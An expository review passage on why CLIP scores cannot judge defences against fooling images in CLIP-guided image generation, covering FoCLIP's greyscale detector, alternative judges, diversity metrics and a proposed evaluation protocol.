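A CLIP score can't show whether a defence works if the method under test also optimises that score. The optimiser searches for images that score well, regardless of what they show, so an image that wrongly gets a high score during generation will get one again when the same CLIP model is used to evaluate it.

In an invented example, a generator of dog images is trained towards "cat", and at three points during training people name the animal they see in 100 of its images.

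| Training steps | Average CLIP score | Images that people call a cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 300 | 0.27 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 0.35 | 45% |

Someone who knew only the CLIP scores would keep the last generator, although the one before it makes nearly twice as many recognisable cats.

### Why the bias works against defences

A simple model shows who loses from this. Write the score of an image x as

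s(x) = m(x) + e(x)

where m is the part that reflects a real match with the text and e is CLIP's error. An optimiser raises the sum, often by raising e. A defence that stops e from rising lowers the final score even if the match is just as good, so a successful defence can look like a failure. D'Orazio and colleagues saw this pattern when they removed the robust start from implicit inversion: the CLIP score went up and the FID got worse.

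Suppose a second model scores the same image as m(x) + e′(x). If the two models' errors are unrelated, raising e leaves e′ unchanged on average, so only a better match raises the second score. But similar models share some of their errors. If the errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.6, a rise of 0.10 in e would raise e′ by 0.06 on average. Another CLIP model is therefore a better judge than the guide itself, but it is not independent of the guide. Nichol and colleagues suspected this problem with the CLIP model that scored GLIDE's images.

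A model may also score higher when it shares the judge's architecture. Ganz and Elad used a ViT-B/32 to score images from CLIP-JEM, and the CLIP-JEM version with that same architecture got the highest score despite its poor FID.

### High scores in acceptable pictures

Fooling images don't have to look like static. In November 2025, *FoCLIP* extended the search for images that score well on many captions, and minimised

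L = − meanₖ s(x, cₖ) + α · varianceₖ s(x, cₖ) + β · P(x)

where the cₖ are the target captions. The first term raises the average score, the variance term keeps any caption from falling behind, and P penalises colour values outside a permitted range.

The search started from a picture of sunflowers and used the titles of ten famous artworks as targets. It reached an average score of nearly 0.66, while real artworks score about 0.3 with their own titles. The average rise was 42.7% for the artwork titles and 27.3% for ImageNet categories. The picture stayed about as clear as the original, but this was judged by eye, and P doesn't compare the two.

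Converting the images to greyscale revealed the fooling images, because their CLIP scores fell by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. At those rates, a fooling image would drop from 0.66 to 0.24, and a real photograph only from 0.30 to 0.27. The paper suggests that CLIP relies heavily on colour, so much of what the search adjusts is colour.

The detector in *FoCLIP* measures this change for each image:

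D(x) = meanₖ | s(x, cₖ) − s(grey(x), cₖ) |

The detector flags an image if both D(x) and D(x)/s(x) exceed their thresholds. Its best result was 91%, which the paper calls accuracy in some places and precision (the share of flagged images that really were altered) in another. The test used photographs from 25 ImageNet categories, each paired with an altered copy. The paper describes tuning the thresholds but doesn't mention a separate set of test images, so the 91% may overstate how well the detector works on new images.

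The search had also optimised each photograph towards its own category, so an altered photograph of a dog still showed a dog. The detector therefore learned to recognise traces of optimisation rather than a mismatch with the text. That makes it a doubtful test of CLIP-guided generation, where every image, good or bad, has been optimised. It could also penalise a correct picture of "a red apple", because the picture matches that text less well in grey.

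According to *FoCLIP*, which doesn't test the claim, an attacker who knows about the detector faces conflicting goals because raising the score tends to increase D as well. One obvious attack would raise s(x) and s(grey(x)) together. A simpler one would search only among grey pictures. Greyscale conversion leaves these unchanged, so D is zero whatever the score, and the detector can never flag them. A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels would still give the attacker 50,176 values to adjust. Nobody seems to have tried either attack on this detector, but random conversion to grey didn't protect segmentation networks against an attack that took the conversion into account.

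Freiberger and colleagues trained a separate network to detect their limited-change fooling images. It correctly classified 99.01% of 10,000 test images, half of which were altered. This is stronger evidence, because the test images were new to the network. But the altered images all came from the same kind of search against the same CLIP model, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who tried to evade it. That can matter a great deal, because the group's other defence, narrowing the gap between image and text embeddings, worked far better against old fooling images than against new ones made to beat it.

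### Other judges

The easiest change is to keep CLIP as the judge and reword the text. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) altered pictures of six kinds of animal to lower their score with the template "A photo of a" followed by the animal's name. That score fell for every picture, but scores with richer descriptions of the same animal often did not. These attacks lowered scores, whereas guidance raises them, so the result may not carry over to guidance. Still, a gain that disappears when the text is reworded is suspect. Rewording can't reveal a weakness that affects every description, such as one that lets an image score well with almost any text.

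**A different encoder** removes more of the shared error. Like CLIP, SigLIP learned from images and texts and can be fooled by direct attacks, so it is useful only while nothing optimises its score. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it needs example pictures of the target. In *AIR*, Liu and colleagues used both models to measure how close generated images came to such examples.

Neither distance penalises copying, because a near-copy of an example is close to that example. The method in *HyperGAN-CLIP* (2024), which originally trained on a single image for each target, collapsed severely in these tests, yet its images had the best DINOv2 distance of the five methods on two of eight targets. *StyleDomain* (2022) found the same problem with text. It measured quality with a larger CLIP model that had not guided the training, and four ways of adapting a generator got comparable scores, although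 one had collapsed to a single image.

**FID** doesn't depend on CLIP, but it needs many real images of the target, and there is no large photographic collection of werewolves. *Few-shot Image Generation via Cross-domain Correspondence* warns that FID can also miss copying when the collection is small. On about 300 face sketches, that paper's method and FreezeD, which retrains a GAN with part of its discriminator frozen, had almost equal FIDs (45.7 and 46.5). But FreezeD's images were mostly small variations on a few pictures, and its intra-LPIPS, a measure of diversity, was clearly lower (0.39 against 0.45).

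**Human choice** is the most direct test of whether an image shows what the text says. It is much weaker on variety if people see only a few images. Jeon and colleagues showed four from each method. Suppose a generator could make only 20 different cats, all equally likely. The chance that four random images would all differ is

(19/20) × (18/20) × (17/20) ≈ 73%

so most people would see no repetition at all. A grid of 20 images would almost certainly contain repeats. The question matters too. For quality, Jeon and colleagues asked which image looked most like a dog while preserving the content of the source, so one answer had to cover two different goals.

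Robust scores such as CLIP-JEM's resist the tiny changes that can reverse plain CLIP's rankings. They also seem to handle visible noise better. Ganz and Elad blended edited pictures with random noise and found that plain CLIP scored moderately noisy versions higher than the clean ones, while CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased. But a robust score can still be high for an image that shows the written word instead of the object, and the evaluation is circular again if the same model guides the generator. The score also can't detect mode collapse, because it rates images one at a time.

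### Measuring variety

Intra-LPIPS ignores distances between clusters, so the score depends on the number of clusters. Tests without training examples usually use ten clusters. If a generator makes exactly ten different images, each image gets its own cluster and the generator scores zero, the same as one that makes a single image.

Artefacts can also raise intra-LPIPS, as can adding different noise to copies of a single image. When Liu and colleagues tested six starting points for AIR's extra loss, the one with the worst FID for cats had the highest intra-LPIPS (0.482, against 0.463 for their chosen setting). For "Ukiyo-e", HyperGAN-CLIP collapsed but still scored 0.465, slightly above StyleGAN-NADA's 0.458.

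Measuring the spread of CLIP embeddings avoids using clusters but can bring the circularity back. Jeon and colleagues measured spread with the same CLIP model that guided the training. If faint patterns can move an embedding a long way, they can also increase the measured spread of pictures that look alike. Measuring spread with a model that played no part in the training is safer.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested recall on artificial data with five real clusters, and it correctly measured the share of clusters that each generator covered. Recall is harder to measure on images, because the spheres it draws around generated images become very large for strange, isolated ones. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) points out that these spheres can include real images that the generator could never make. Recall can also be near zero for every method, as in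 the one-shot sketch experiment, and then it can't rank them.

The 2020 paper proposed coverage instead, which draws the spheres around the real images and counts how many contain at least one generated image. This reduces the influence of strange outputs, but recall and coverage sometimes rank models differently. In *StudioGAN* (2022), ReACGAN generally had lower recall than BigGAN but higher coverage.

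Coverage has a weakness too. One generated image is enough to fill a sphere, so a few images can cover a dense region, as *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) notes. A generator that repeats the same cat nine times out of ten would still make 1,000 other images in a sample of 10,000, and those might cover most of the real cats. The average distance between pairs of images would reveal the problem, since 81% of pairs would show the same cat twice. *CADMA* (November 2026) criticised both recall and coverage for reducing variety to geometry, and proposed matching real and generated images under capacity limits.

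### A minimum test

No single measure detects both failures, but a fairly small experiment could:

1. Adapt the same source generator with and without the defence, using the same guide and latent codes and at least three random seeds. Include one target with plenty of real photographs, such as cats, and one artistic style. Choose all settings on other targets.
2. Show people 400 images from each generator, one at a time, and ask which of ten texts fits, with "none" as an option. This gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. Add a judge of a different design and several wordings of the prompt. If the guide's score rises but recognition doesn't, the generator is probably fooling the guide.
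3. Attack the defence afresh. For a modified score, let an optimiser that knows every detail of it change pixels freely, and count how many real photographs the result outscores. For a training loss, continue well beyond the recommended number of steps.
4. Compare variety at equal recognition. A generator that barely changes its dogs will keep their variety, so save several versions from each run and compare those that people recognise equally often. Ask people to find repeats in grids of 20 images. Measure intra-LPIPS and the average DINOv2 distance between pairs on 1,000 images, and add precision and coverage where real photographs exist.
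5. Run the automatic measures of variety on two controls: the source generator, and one good image repeated 1,000 times with different faint noise. Discard any measure that doesn't put the repeated image far below the source generator.

The defence passes if people recognise its images at least as often as those made without it, the fresh attack succeeds less often than it does against the undefended system, and the grids contain fewer repeats when recognition rates are equal. The score from the CLIP model that guides generation should not count towards the result.
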